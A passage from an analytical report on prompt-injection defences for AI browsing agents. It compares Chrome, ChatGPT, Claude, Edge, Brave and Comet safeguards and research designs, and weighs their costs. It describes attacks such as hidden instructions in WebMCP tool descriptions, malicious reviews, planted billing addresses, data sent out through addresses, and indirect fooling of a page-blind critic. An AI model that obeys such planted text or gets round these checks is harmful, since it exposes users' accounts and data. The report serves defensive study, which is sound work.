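WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol), a proposed web standard, could make some of these limits easier to write. It lets a site offer agents named tools, each with a description and a list of accepted inputs. An agent could call a shop's "checkout" tool instead of looking for the right button. According to Google (2026), developers can try WebMCP on their sites in a public trial that began with Chrome 149, and the design may still change.

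A named tool is easier to regulate than a click, but the site chooses the name and writes the description. Google (2026) warns agent developers that a malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name, description or inputs, and that an honest site's tool can return hostile text written by someone else, such as a customer's comment. A "get reviews" tool on the shop page would pass on the malicious review just as a snapshot would.

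Google (2026) asks site developers to attach hints to their tools. One hint marks tools whose results may include text from outsiders. Another marks consequential actions, such as bank transfers, so that the browser or agent can ask the user first. A third marks read-only tools. These hints resemble SPIDES's labels but are much coarser, because a single hint covers everything a tool returns.

The hints also depend on the site's honesty. Google advises agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hint says otherwise, which is a sensible default when a developer forgets to add a hint. But a dishonest site can mark a harmful tool as read-only. Google's advice to restrict an agent to sites relevant to the task is more useful against such a site, because it doesn't rely on anything the site provides.

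Some of the other advice is less reliable than its presentation suggests. Google lists telling the model about the untrusted-content hint among its deterministic guardrails, but this works only if the model follows the instruction, so it is a probabilistic defence. Google also suggests encoding untrusted text in Base64, which turns it into letters, digits and a few symbols, so that an attacker can't fake the marker that ends the untrusted passage. The model still has to decode and read the text, though, and may then obey instructions in it.

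Tools can also change after an agent has started work. Yu and Yeh (2026) describe how a third-party script on a page could add malicious tools during a session. COBRA partly addresses this problem in the older Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents use tools outside the browser. It stores a fingerprint of each tool description that the user approves, and stops if the description later changes.

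Zingrillo and colleagues also tested COBRA on 1,223 attacks that used malicious MCP tool descriptions. It blocked all 1,210 that changed which tool the agent called or what inputs it supplied. In the other 13, the call looked exactly like a legitimate one, and the harm happened on the server, where COBRA couldn't observe it. The same can happen to a person who clicks a button on a dishonest site.

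Responsibility for mistakes is also unsettled. W3C's slide deck *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* gives the example of a user who only wanted to see a final basket and an agent that misunderstood the shop's tool. The slides raise the question of whether to blame the agent for misreading the tool or the site for giving it an ambiguous name, and they leave open how much protection the standard itself should provide.

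Site owners may be slow to offer any of this. Zingrillo and colleagues point out that some earn advertising revenue from human visitors, or may not want to expose their operations to agents. Meng and colleagues doubt that sites will soon offer MCP tools widely, noting that most websites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. They consider sitemaps a much lighter demand, but sitemaps and page labels also need site owners' cooperation.

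## Which limits have browser makers put into their products?

The limits browser makers have shipped rely on what the browser already has, such as the user's request, page addresses and a list of sensitive sites, because browser makers can't wait for site owners to publish sitemaps or labels. Google has described its design in the most detail.

### Chrome's origin sets

Google launched auto browse, which lets Gemini click and type in Chrome, on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). Seven weeks earlier, Parker (2025) explained in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* how Google planned to contain it. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, accepts that the model planning the actions is "inherently vulnerable" to planted instructions because it reads web pages. The other parts of the design limit what that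 model can reach.

The main limit is called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, the browser keeps two lists:

- Read-only origins are those whose content Gemini may see.
- Read-writable origins are those where Gemini may also click and type.

The planning model proposes origins, and a separate gating function decides whether each one is relevant to the task. The gating function sees no web content, so a planted instruction can't reach it directly. Chrome can then enforce the lists in code by withholding content from the model. If a page contains a frame, such as an advert, from an unlisted origin, the model doesn't see that frame.

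Suppose the user asks Gemini to buy the earbuds and record the price in an online spreadsheet. The shop and the spreadsheet would be read-writable, and a magazine's review site might be read-only. The user's mailbox would be on neither list. If the malicious review contained an instruction to search the mailbox, the agent could do so only if the gating function first classified email as relevant to buying earbuds.

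In Chrome, as in CELLMATE, a model chooses the permissions and code enforces them. But CELLMATE's permissions stay fixed, while Chrome's lists can grow during the task, and the model proposing additions may already have read the malicious review. Chrome's lists limit which sites a misled agent can reach, but each permission covers a whole origin, and the lists don't track data the agent moves between approved sites. Since the shop is read-writable, they would not stop the agent from posting the card details in a public reply there or copying them into the spreadsheet.

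Before Chrome opens an origin that isn't on the lists, a model judges whether that origin is relevant, even if the page itself started the navigation. An address written by a model could carry private data out, as in EchoLeak, so ordinary code restricts such addresses to known public ones.

### A critic that never reads the page

On approved sites, Chrome uses the User Alignment Critic, a second Gemini model that reviews each action before it happens. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not unfiltered web content. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and the planning model tries again. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

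Parker names the dual-model design and CaMeL as partial inspirations, but Chrome reverses their arrangement. The model that reads the page also proposes the actions, and a separate critic, which doesn't see the page, can only refuse them. This lets Gemini work on ordinary sites. However, planted text can still change the agent's plan, and when it does, the user's safety depends on the critic's judgement.

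The critic would probably veto a public reply containing card details, because the user only wanted earbuds. Hossen's planted note about billing data looks harder to catch. Registering an address sounds like part of the setup the user requested, and a critic that can't see the page may be unable to tell that a stranger supplied the address.

Brave's AI browsing feature includes a similar "alignment checker", which receives the user's request and the agent's response but no raw page content. Brave acknowledges that a page could manipulate the agent's response in order to mislead the checker. Parker says the web can't poison Chrome's critic "directly", which doesn't rule out the same indirect attack.

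### When Chrome asks the user

Chrome also asks the user to approve before the agent opens a sensitive site, such as a bank or a site with medical information, and before Chrome signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. Ordinary code identifies sensitive sites by checking each address against a list.

Chrome makes a weaker promise about purchases, payments and messages. Parker writes that the agent "will try to" pause and either get permission or let the user complete the step. Recognising a purchase is harder than recognising a bank's address, and Chrome uses both code and models to decide when to ask.

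While the agent works, a classifier scans every page for planted instructions and stops the agent from acting on content it flags. Google also runs automated attacks against the whole system and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

The first version of this design that Google shipped tracked only the read-writable set, and Parker doesn't say whether the agent could read content from outside it. In the University of Washington tests in early 2026, Gemini could read frames from other origins, so the restriction on reading was probably not fully in force then. In *Future Mode Part 2*, on 4 August, Berschadski (2026) again described the critic and the restriction to relevant origins, this time for business customers, but didn't mention a read-only set. It is therefore unclear whether Chrome now hides unrelated frames from the agent.

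Berschadski also makes a stronger claim than Parker about confirmations, writing that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action. The post describes no new mechanism to support this, so Parker's "will try to" is the safer description. Gemini in Chrome was among the products in Zenity's PleaseFix demonstrations that same month.

### Keeping the agent out of the user's accounts

Chrome's agent works in the user's signed-in browser. Some other products can keep the agent out of the user's accounts, which removes much of its ambient authority.

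Users of OpenAI's Atlas browser could run its agent in a logged-out mode, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), published at the browser's launch on 21 October. In this mode, the agent had no open accounts to misuse, even if a page manipulated it. The agent would also pause on financial sites and some other sensitive ones to make sure the user was watching.

OpenAI no longer offers Atlas. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported the decision in July, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date on which Atlas would stop working. Three products now do its work, and they treat the user's accounts differently:

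- The cloud browser runs on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* states that it has its own cookies and doesn't use sign-ins from the user's device.
- The browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app also keeps separate data, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.
- The Chrome extension is meant for tasks that need the user's existing sessions, such as reading Gmail. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the built-in browser for public pages.

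The first two begin without access to any account, much like Atlas's logged-out mode. But many useful tasks require an account, and the protection shrinks each time the user signs in to one. The cloud browser keeps the user signed in until the session expires, so an agent working on a later, unrelated task may still have access. OpenAI keeps the password from the model by having the user type it into a special form, but a misled agent doesn't need the password if the account is already open.

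The cloud browser can also keep working after the user closes the computer. Requiring the user to watch would make this pointless, so OpenAI relies on the agent to stop and ask for confirmation before payments, bookings and other commitments.

Brave requires its agent to run in a separate browser profile, which shares no cookies, sign-ins or other site data with the user's main profile. The agent is off by default, and users must enable an experimental setting to use it. Since May 2026, that setting has been available in every release channel, including the ordinary version of the browser. Brave keeps the agent's profile after its window closes, so the separation weakens if the user signs in to accounts there.

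Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, health or government accounts, but leaves users to set one up. Its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly advises against using the agent to manage financial accounts, medical information or sensitive work accounts.

Edge takes a middle course by blocking its agent, now called Browse with Copilot, from using saved passwords, autofill data and the browser's wallet, but letting it use cookies. According to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, cookies sign the agent in automatically wherever the user is already signed in. Blocking passwords therefore protects accounts the user has signed out of, but does little for a mailbox left open all day. Browse with Copilot can also type into pages, so the University of Washington researchers' favourable ranking of Edge doesn't apply to it.

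### Permission for each site

Most makers also let the user decide which sites the agent may work on. When Microsoft previewed Edge's agent on 23 October 2025, the default "Balanced" setting allowed it on a curated list of sites and required approval elsewhere, according to Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025). "Strict" required approval for every site. A third setting, "Light", now lets the agent act on most sites without asking, although Microsoft labels it the least secure.

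OpenAI's three products ask the user before the agent uses a new site. In the cloud browser, the user can instead have ChatGPT review each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe. The user can also allow every site, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. The Chrome extension has a similar "always allow" setting, which OpenAI marks "Elevated Risk".

Anthropic limits its Chrome extension through user permissions and blocked categories of sites. When it began testing the extension in August 2025, it blocked sites with financial services, adult content and pirated content, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. It still blocks adult and pirated content but now lets users give permission for financial sites.

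All these lists classify sites by who operates them, so approving the earbud shop also approves the page with the malicious review. Edge's Balanced setting doesn't even require approval for "popular, commonly trusted websites", which include many such pages.

Brave doesn't ask the user about each site, arguing that frequent prompts with little context teach people to ignore warnings. It asks only about actions that its alignment checker flags. This avoids pointless interruptions, but whether the user is asked then depends on a model's output. How carefully people read such requests matters for every product here.

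Organisations can set tighter limits than these. Microsoft's *Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser* (2025) describes a version of the agent that works only on sites the employer has approved, and recommends starting with a short list. Anthropic's business customers can set similar lists. In organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for American health privacy law, its agent can't open any site until an account owner allows some.

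### From an approved plan to a second opinion

In the older version of Claude in Chrome's side panel, a user in manual mode first approves a plan that lists the websites Claude will use. Claude must then ask before using any other site. This is a simple form of task-specific permission, which the user grants before Claude reads any pages for the task. Claude in Chrome has since moved towards a different kind of control.

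The newer panel has no such plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, in its November 2026 version, describes three modes:

- In "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action, though the user can allow all actions on a site.
- In "Automatically approve", the default, Claude reviews its own actions and blocks any that seem unsafe. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking about each step.
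- In "Skip all approvals", nothing checks the actions automatically.

The default is much more convenient than approving every click, and Anthropic's own tests of automatic screening found the near-zero attack success rates described earlier. But it replaces the user's approval with screening by a model, so some attacks can still succeed.

### Actions that are off limits

The firmest limits remove an ability from the agent, so they hold even if a page has completely fooled the model. After PleaseFix, Perplexity stopped Comet's agent from opening local file addresses. Microsoft's 2025 preview blocked Edge's agent from downloading files, launching other apps, opening the browser's settings and granting a site new permissions, such as access to the camera.

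Anthropic publishes a list of actions, including making purchases and creating accounts, that Claude may not take in any mode. On the shop page, Claude could find the earbuds, but the user would have to buy them. Anthropic doesn't say how it enforces each item. The list also bans "completing instructions from emails or web content". Ordinary code can't recognise every such instruction, so at least this ban must depend on the model.

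Anthropic's documentation is also inconsistent about whether Claude can enter sensitive data. The safety guide prohibits it, while the permissions guide allows it with the user's explicit approval.

Some prohibitions have been loosened. In August 2026, Anthropic's permissions guide still banned Claude from permanently deleting emails and files, but by November Claude could do so with explicit permission. The agent in Atlas couldn't download files at launch, whereas the one in OpenAI's desktop app can. These changes make the agents more useful, and a confirmation may be enough protection for a download, but users can't assume that last year's limits still apply.

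### Comet and Firefox

Perplexity has mostly moved in the opposite direction, adding controls to a browser that began with few. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed AI agents, describes Comet rather differently from Perplexity's own announcements. It places Comet in the top two levels of its autonomy scale because the agent proceeds without approval once started. The survey's separate entry, *Comet*, adds that the reviewers never saw the agent pause for approval, though the user could stop it at any time.

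Yet Perplexity had announced new controls in November 2025. According to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, users could work manually, allow the agent to act once, or give it standing permission, and Comet would ask before logging in or buying anything. The Hans India's *Perplexity's Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* also reported that the agent would operate only with permissions the user had approved. The reviewers may have tested an earlier version, or tried only tasks that didn't trigger a request for permission.

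Users can also keep Comet's assistant off particular sites or turn off its web actions entirely, according to TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot*.

Perplexity's main automatic defence is BrowseSafe, a classifier that scans pages for planted instructions. It detects 91% of attacks, according to The Decoder. Perplexity also restricts the agent's tools and requires confirmation for sensitive steps, according to CIOL's *Perplexity Introduces BrowseSafe to Secure AI Browsing from Hidden Threats*. Before launching its Comet browser, Perplexity commissioned a security audit that found four ways to exploit prompt injection, according to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026).

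Firefox, the most restrictive product in the University of Washington tests, owed much of its protection to not having a browsing agent.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a setting called Lockdown Mode for organisations on 13 February 2026, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. Like Apple's setting of the same name, it is meant for a small group at higher risk, such as executives and security teams.

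ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode aims to stop private data from reaching an attacker. With it on, ChatGPT can read only cached copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests that could carry the data out. The setting also turns off agent mode, file downloads and the research feature that reads many sites. Code enforces these limits, so they don't depend on a model recognising an attack.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes gaps in the protection. Planted instructions in a cached page or an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer. The user can switch the mode off for a single chat. The mode doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's Chrome extension works through Codex, so Lockdown Mode may not restrict it.

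In company accounts, connected apps may remain available if administrators allow them. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable an action that changes something, even in a trusted app, unless they know no attacker could see the result. SPIDES similarly compares a destination with the permitted readers of the data, but under OpenAI's advice an administrator has to make that judgement in advance.

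Willison (2026) praised Lockdown Mode because its limits don't depend on AI systems that an attacker could also fool. He also concluded from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data.

### The safeguards compared

Makers don't always state whether code or a model enforces a safeguard, so some entries below are inferences from their descriptions. Dates refer to the announcement or, for a help page, to a recent version. A dash means the maker describes no way to switch the safeguard off.

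| Safeguard | Date | Enforced by | On by default | User can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome: origin sets | Dec 2025 | A model chooses origins, code enforces the lists | Yes | – |
| Chrome: User Alignment Critic | Dec 2025 | Model | Yes | – |
| Chrome: check on model-written addresses | Dec 2025 | Code | Yes | – |
| Chrome: confirmation for sensitive sites and sign-in | Dec 2025 | Code | Yes | – |
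| Chrome: confirmation for purchases and messages | Dec 2025 | Code and models | Yes | – |
| ChatGPT cloud browser: approval for new sites | Oct 2026 | Code | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT: Lockdown Mode | Feb 2026 | Code | No | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome: blocked site categories | Aug 2025 | Code | Yes | – |
| Claude in Chrome: screening of actions | Nov 2026 | Model | Yes, in the newer panel | Yes |
| Edge: approval for unfamiliar sites | Oct 2025 | Code | Yes | Yes |
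| Edge: no saved passwords or autofill | Oct 2025 | Code | Yes | – |
| Comet: page scanning | 2025 | Model | Yes | – |
| Comet: no local file addresses | Feb 2026 | Code | Yes | – |
| Brave: separate profile | May 2026 | Code | Yes, once the agent is on | No |
| Brave: alignment checker | May 2026 | Model | Yes, once the agent is on | – |
| Firefox: frames left out | Early 2026 | Code | Yes | – |

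Code mostly controls which sites, accounts and browser features the agent can reach. Once the agent is on an approved site, a model or the user usually decides whether a particular click is safe.

### Guarantees that no maker offers

None of these makers describes a browsing agent that would pass Zverev and colleagues' worst-case test. None hides reviews from the planning model, as content masking does, or tracks whether a purchase followed from reading a review, as SPIDES does. Google's business version of Chrome comes closest to controlling data flows. Berschadski writes that it inspects what the agent transfers and can block sensitive data from reaching public AI models. But it filters only certain kinds of data and doesn't record which page influenced the agent.

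Browser makers give several reasons for not setting stricter limits. Google says it aims to make attacks "difficult and costly", and Parker writes that it is hard to balance security against friction before seeing how people's tasks interact with the limits. Brave points out that a model's actions are hard to restrict because users can ask for almost anything on almost any site, and the model may respond differently to the same request each time. Microsoft presented its 2025 preview as an experiment for a small group of users, and was still testing a way to monitor a model's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from its task.

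OpenAI argues that users who are comfortable with the remaining risk should be able to accept it. It says Lockdown Mode turns some features off completely, including agent mode, because the company can't give strong deterministic guarantees that data will stay safe while they are on.

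## What do the limits cost in finished tasks, time, money and interruptions?

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode gets its guarantee by switching the agent off, so the user loses everything the agent could do. The research designs try to keep the agent working. Their papers report how many ordinary tasks it still finishes, how much slower and more expensive it becomes, and sometimes how often it stops to ask the user something. Most of these figures look encouraging, but several look less so given what the researchers compared them with.

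### What "57%" and "97%" are percentages of

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA, which plans without seeing the screen, keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer tasks. That figure is based on 109 tasks, of which CaMeL-NOVA finished 62 within five attempts and only 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt. These appear to be exactly the tasks that the undefended agent solved. Without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.7% on the benchmark (139 of 369 tasks), but OSWorld counts 30 of those 139 as successes by default because no program can check them, which leaves 109.

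Allowing five attempts is reasonable when the task is to change a font size and someone can pick out the attempt that worked. An agent that buys earbuds can't try five plans and keep the best, because every plan that reaches "Buy" may place an order, so 28.4% is the better guide for tasks like that. The true gap may be wider, because the undefended agent was limited to 15 steps per task, and its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%. On the other hand, CaMeL-NOVA's results depended mostly on how good the planning model was, and planning models have improved since.

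COBRA's 97% has a different baseline. Zingrillo and colleagues used their own benchmark to compare COBRA, which adds limits to each branch of a plan, with a plain dual-model agent. That agent already has to plan blind, which is the more burdensome part, so the 97% measures only the additional effect of the branch limits. This effect is small, since COBRA blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 harmless runs.

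For the full cost, the comparison has to be with an ordinary agent. Zingrillo and colleagues provide one on OSWorld-MCP, a version of the benchmark in which agents can also call tools. It has 361 tasks, and each agent had up to five attempts at each:

| Models | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 throughout | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 throughout | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with GPT-5 planning for COBRA | 23.5% | 36.8% |
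| OpenCUA-32B, with GPT-5 planning for COBRA | 30.7% | 33.2% |

COBRA finished about three quarters as many tasks as the ordinary agent when both used Sonnet 5, and three fifths as many when both used Kimi. The gains in the last two rows come from giving a weak model a strong planner, and the comparison includes no ordinary agent running on GPT-5.

The losses also varied by application. Sonnet 5 completed 14 of 47 spreadsheet tasks, down from 35, presumably because the right next step often depends on what is in the cells. It completed 15 of 46 Chrome tasks, down from 20, but 18 of 23 code editor tasks, up from 14. None of the websites had a sitemap, so COBRA restricted only which sites the agent could contact. Its tighter limits on what the agent does at each site might block more legitimate work.

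### Smaller losses

Prismata, which hides or disables the parts of a page that a task doesn't need, reduced task completion much less in its own tests. Villa and colleagues ran it on WebArena with GPT-5.4-mini. With no attack, completion fell from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks the agent finished without it. Under attack, completion rose from 4.5% to 23.0%, because an agent that obeys a malicious pop-up rarely returns to its task.

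If a share *q* of tasks runs into such an attack, these four numbers imply that the undefended agent finishes 29.9 − 25.4*q* per cent of its tasks and the protected one finishes 26.6 − 3.6*q* per cent. The two rates are equal when *q* is about 0.15, so Prismata helps the agent finish more tasks only if more than roughly one task in seven meets a pop-up like those in the test. Few people are likely to encounter attacks that often, so the case for Prismata has to rest on the harm it prevents, which the completion rate doesn't measure.

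The small loss is hard to interpret because the baseline is low. An agent that fails 70% of its tasks may never reach the steps Prismata would have blocked. A better agent might run into those blocks more often, or it might find ways around them.

Labelling mistakes account for some of the loss. Villa and colleagues had an expert label 20 pages by hand and compared the result with six models' labels. The most cautious model, GPT-5.4-nano, almost never allowed an element that the expert restricted, but it withheld about 17% of the elements that the expert allowed. Withholding too much is the safer kind of error, though it may mean that the agent can't find a button the user can see.

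SOPGuard only pauses the agent before it types text from one site into another and hides nothing, so it should have little effect on task completion. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on four benchmarks. On Mind2Web with GPT-5.4, for example, the score fell from 32.8% to 32.4%. The agent finished every task on one of the four benchmarks both with and without SOPGuard, so that benchmark was too easy to reveal a loss.

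Nikolić and colleagues found that content masking did not reduce task completion on ten test sites they had built. On GitLab, it prevented the agent from completing a few kinds of task, all of which needed free text from hidden content, such as the email address of a project's most active contributor. When the user could approve such text, the agent was as useful as it was without masking.

### The same tasks for every defence

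Prismata kept 89% of its baseline, COBRA 76% with Sonnet 5, and CaMeL-NOVA 57%, but ranking them by these figures means very little because the tests differed. Prismata worked on websites, while the other two also had to edit spreadsheets and images. The other two had five attempts and used different models. CaMeL-NOVA's baseline was 100% because its test included only tasks that the undefended agent had solved, which excluded any others that CaMeL-NOVA might have solved.

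MicroNet, the closed network of test sites on which Zverev and colleagues compared SPIDES with other defences, removes most of these differences. Every defence faced the same 56 harmless tasks with the same browser and models. The researchers report completion separately for 41 tasks whose steps don't depend on untrusted or private data and 15 whose steps do. Combining the two groups gives these rates:

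| Model | No defence | SOPGuard | Masking | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 56.1% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 66.1% | 58.2% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 48.9% | 67.1% |

With the first three models, SPIDES lowered the share of tasks finished by 5 to 11 percentage points. With Opus 5.5 it seems to have raised the share, because of how the provider's safety classifiers treated some tasks. These tasks included login details or phishing messages, and the classifiers blocked the undefended model's responses to them. SPIDES hid this material from the main model and so avoided some of the blocks.

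Nikolić and colleagues found almost no loss from masking, yet on MicroNet, with GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent completed less than half as many tasks under the same design as it did without it. Masking returns only typed answers, and the MicroNet version had no way to ask the user to approve free text. A defence's usefulness on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on others.

Older benchmarks can miss a limit's drawbacks. WASP's harmless tasks each stay on one website, so a rule that banned every transfer between sites would not block any of them. In MicroNet, 22 of the 56 tasks need such a transfer. However, the same team built MicroNet and SPIDES, so the benchmark isn't neutral. In the harmless runs, the researchers also approved every request the agent made. Some tasks would have gone unfinished if a user had been away.

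### Seconds and cents

Few users would notice the delays added by SOPGuard or CELLMATE. SOPGuard made tasks take between 2.07% and 5.79% longer. On Mind2Web with GPT-5.4, tasks took 135 seconds instead of 132. Meng and colleagues measured a delay of 7.25% to 15% for CELLMATE, which checks the browser's outgoing requests.

Prismata adds more overhead because a model has to judge so many parts of each page. In matched runs of 20 tasks, the agent's own model requests took about 1,650 seconds without Prismata and 1,780 with it, and Prismata's requests took about another 2,350 seconds. Many of these requests run in parallel, so the user's wait would grow by less than the total. The estimated cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62 for all 20 tasks, or from about 5.5 to 8 cents each. Caching kept the increase down, saving $2.92 by reusing work on pages with a familiar layout. An agent visiting unfamiliar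 sites would save less.

Masking multiplied the median cost of a task by 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the model and on whether the task needed hidden content. About 15% of tasks became cheaper. Nikolić and colleagues explain that hiding irrelevant content made the agent more likely to use a site's filter instead of scrolling through a long list.

Zverev and colleagues estimate that SPIDES costs $0.37 to $1.42 per run, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an undefended agent. They ignored discounts for cached text, so the actual costs may be lower. Masking used even more text than SPIDES with three of the five models. It lets the agent ask only narrow questions, so the agent has to ask many of them. Masking averaged between 8 and 34 calls to the quarantined model per task, compared with one to three for SPIDES.

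When an agent plans without seeing the web page, its token use can vary widely with how often the planner runs. CaMeL-NOVA, which writes one plan at the start, used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A variant that called the planner again after every step used 29.6 times as many.

Spending more can also recover some of the lost task completions. Zingrillo and colleagues had GPT-5 write five plans for each task and merge them into one, so that the agent had more fallbacks. With UI-TARS carrying out the plans, COBRA finished 105 of the 361 tasks on the first attempt instead of 78. This cost $0.59 per task, compared with $0.33 for standard planning with retries.

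These amounts are small compared with the value of a person's time. At $20 an hour, a minute of attention costs 33 cents, as much as COBRA's total cost for a typical task. If a defence regularly interrupts the user, the user's time may therefore cost more than the computing.

### Counting interruptions

On MicroNet, SPIDES made 1.84 approval requests per completed task and SOPGuard made 0.22. SOPGuard made fewer mainly because it checks only transfers between sites.

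SOPGuard can interrupt more often than SPIDES when a task needs a harmless transfer between sites. In one task, the agent had to check whether a deals site's discount on a loudspeaker was real by looking the product up on a shopping search engine. SOPGuard interrupted all 25 runs because the product's name was moving from one site to the other, while SPIDES interrupted only four.

A fair comparison has to hold security constant. Zverev and colleagues did this by adding approval requests to the other defences until each gave the same guarantees as SPIDES. An undefended agent, for instance, would need approval before any consequential action once it had untrusted text in view. They then measured the share of tasks that each agent could finish with at most *k* approvals:

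TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with no more than *k* approvals) ÷ (all tasks)

The measure counts a task as completed if it needs at most *k* approvals, so a task that needs three counts at *k* = 3 but not at *k* = 2. At *k* = 0, it counts only tasks the agent finishes alone, and when *k* is very large, it becomes the ordinary completion rate. With a limit of eight approvals, SPIDES finished more tasks than SOPGuard or masking on every model, and it generally finished more at lower limits too.

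The method follows *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Kolluri, who also worked on SPIDES, and the co-authors argue that completion rates and token counts understate the value of deterministic defences because they don't measure the human supervision these defences save. An agent with no reliable limits needs someone to watch every important step, and the usual tables leave out that work.

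Kolluri and colleagues also built an agent that considers the security rules when it plans. If reading a review will restrict what the agent may do afterwards, it can try to finish the restricted steps first or do without the review. On AgentDojo and WASP, this agent acted on its own more often and finished no fewer tasks. Planning therefore affects the number of interruptions, and better planning could probably lower SPIDES's figure of 1.84 without loosening its rules.

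### Would the user say no?

Every guarantee that relies on approval assumes the user will refuse harmful requests, as the ideal user in the MicroNet tests did. For attacks that used false data, Zverev and colleagues had a second model judge whether the attacker's data had affected the action, which is information that users at home don't have.

If a real user wrongly approves a harmful request with probability *a*, the success rate against SPIDES of attacks that need one approval rises from 0% to *a*. Requiring a second approval would lower that rate, but not as far as *a*², because someone who has accepted the first step of a plan is likely to accept the next.

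Users would also get very little practice at refusing requests. If one task in 1,000 led to a single hostile request, a user asked for 1.84 approvals per task would see about 1,840 requests over those 1,000 tasks. Approving all of them without reading would be wrong only once.

Research on older prompts suggests that people learn this lesson, though not always. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption certificate, compared with about a third of Firefox's. One possible reason for this difference is that Firefox could save an exception, so its users saw the same warning less often.

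Routine permission requests fared worse. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined the screen that listed an app's permissions before installation. Only 17% of participants paid attention to it, and 3% of those surveyed online could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant.

An approval request from an agent is more like the permission screen than the malware warning, because it appears often, is usually harmless, and delays something users have already asked for. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts, and it gave approval fatigue as a reason for letting a classifier make some of these decisions. Most of the requests were presumably fine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. It does mean that the prompts rarely change what happens, and it doesn't show how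 many bad requests users approved.

How well users can judge an approval request also depends on its content. If the agent has read reviews before a purchase, SPIDES requires approval whether the reviews were honest or malicious, so the request alone is not evidence of an attack. The user could still catch a bad order by checking the product, price and delivery address. SOPGuard's warning names the two sites involved, and "from your bank to a public forum" should worry most people. A request to reveal hidden text for the rest of a task would be much harder to judge.

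The timing of the agent's questions may matter too. COBRA asks its questions before it opens any page, and nothing on a page can trigger another one later. The user therefore answers with the task fresh in mind and no attacker involved. When approvals come in the middle of a task, a misled agent could propose one harmful action after another until the user gives in.

When masking is used, each request to approve free text shows the user the hidden passage and lets them edit the proposed answer before the agent receives it. This gives the user about as much information as an approval request can, but they end up reading the stranger's text, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

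### Work for people who never chose the agent

Some of the work falls on site owners, who were not part of the tests. Masking, SPIDES, CELLMATE and COBRA all depend on them for labels or lists of requests, which they would maintain mainly for the benefit of other companies' agents. Masking needs 15 to 30 rules per site, a modest job for someone who knows the site. Labelling without such rules is slower. The expert who labelled pages element by element for Villa and colleagues took about an hour per page.

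Zverev and colleagues compare trust labelling with accessibility labelling. The comparison is fair in terms of effort, but a wrong trust label can let a stranger's review trigger a purchase, while a wrong accessibility label makes a page harder to use.

Prismata requires no work from site owners, but its labelling costs the user the extra 2.6 cents per task. At that price, a user might well choose to pay for the labels and accept some mistakes rather than wait for every shop to write its own.

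## How much autonomy should an agent have while it reads the open web?

Whether a limit is worth its drawbacks depends on how much harm the agent could do without it. Security specialists disagree about this, even though they have seen much the same evidence. Some would never let one agent have certain powers at the same time, while others would allow it under supervision. Browser makers already allow it, with other models doing most of the checks.

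### The lethal trifecta

The bluntest rule comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent becomes dangerous, he argues, when it combines three things:

- access to the user's private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data to an attacker

Willison tells people who connect tools to a model themselves that they should avoid the combination entirely. He makes no exception for products that filter out injected instructions. Vendors often advertise that these products catch 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

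External communication includes any web request, because a request can carry data out, as an image request did in EchoLeak. A link that the user clicks can do the same. A browsing agent makes web requests constantly, and in a signed-in browser it also has access to private data. The rule would therefore bar such an agent from reading anything a stranger may have written, which would leave it very few websites.

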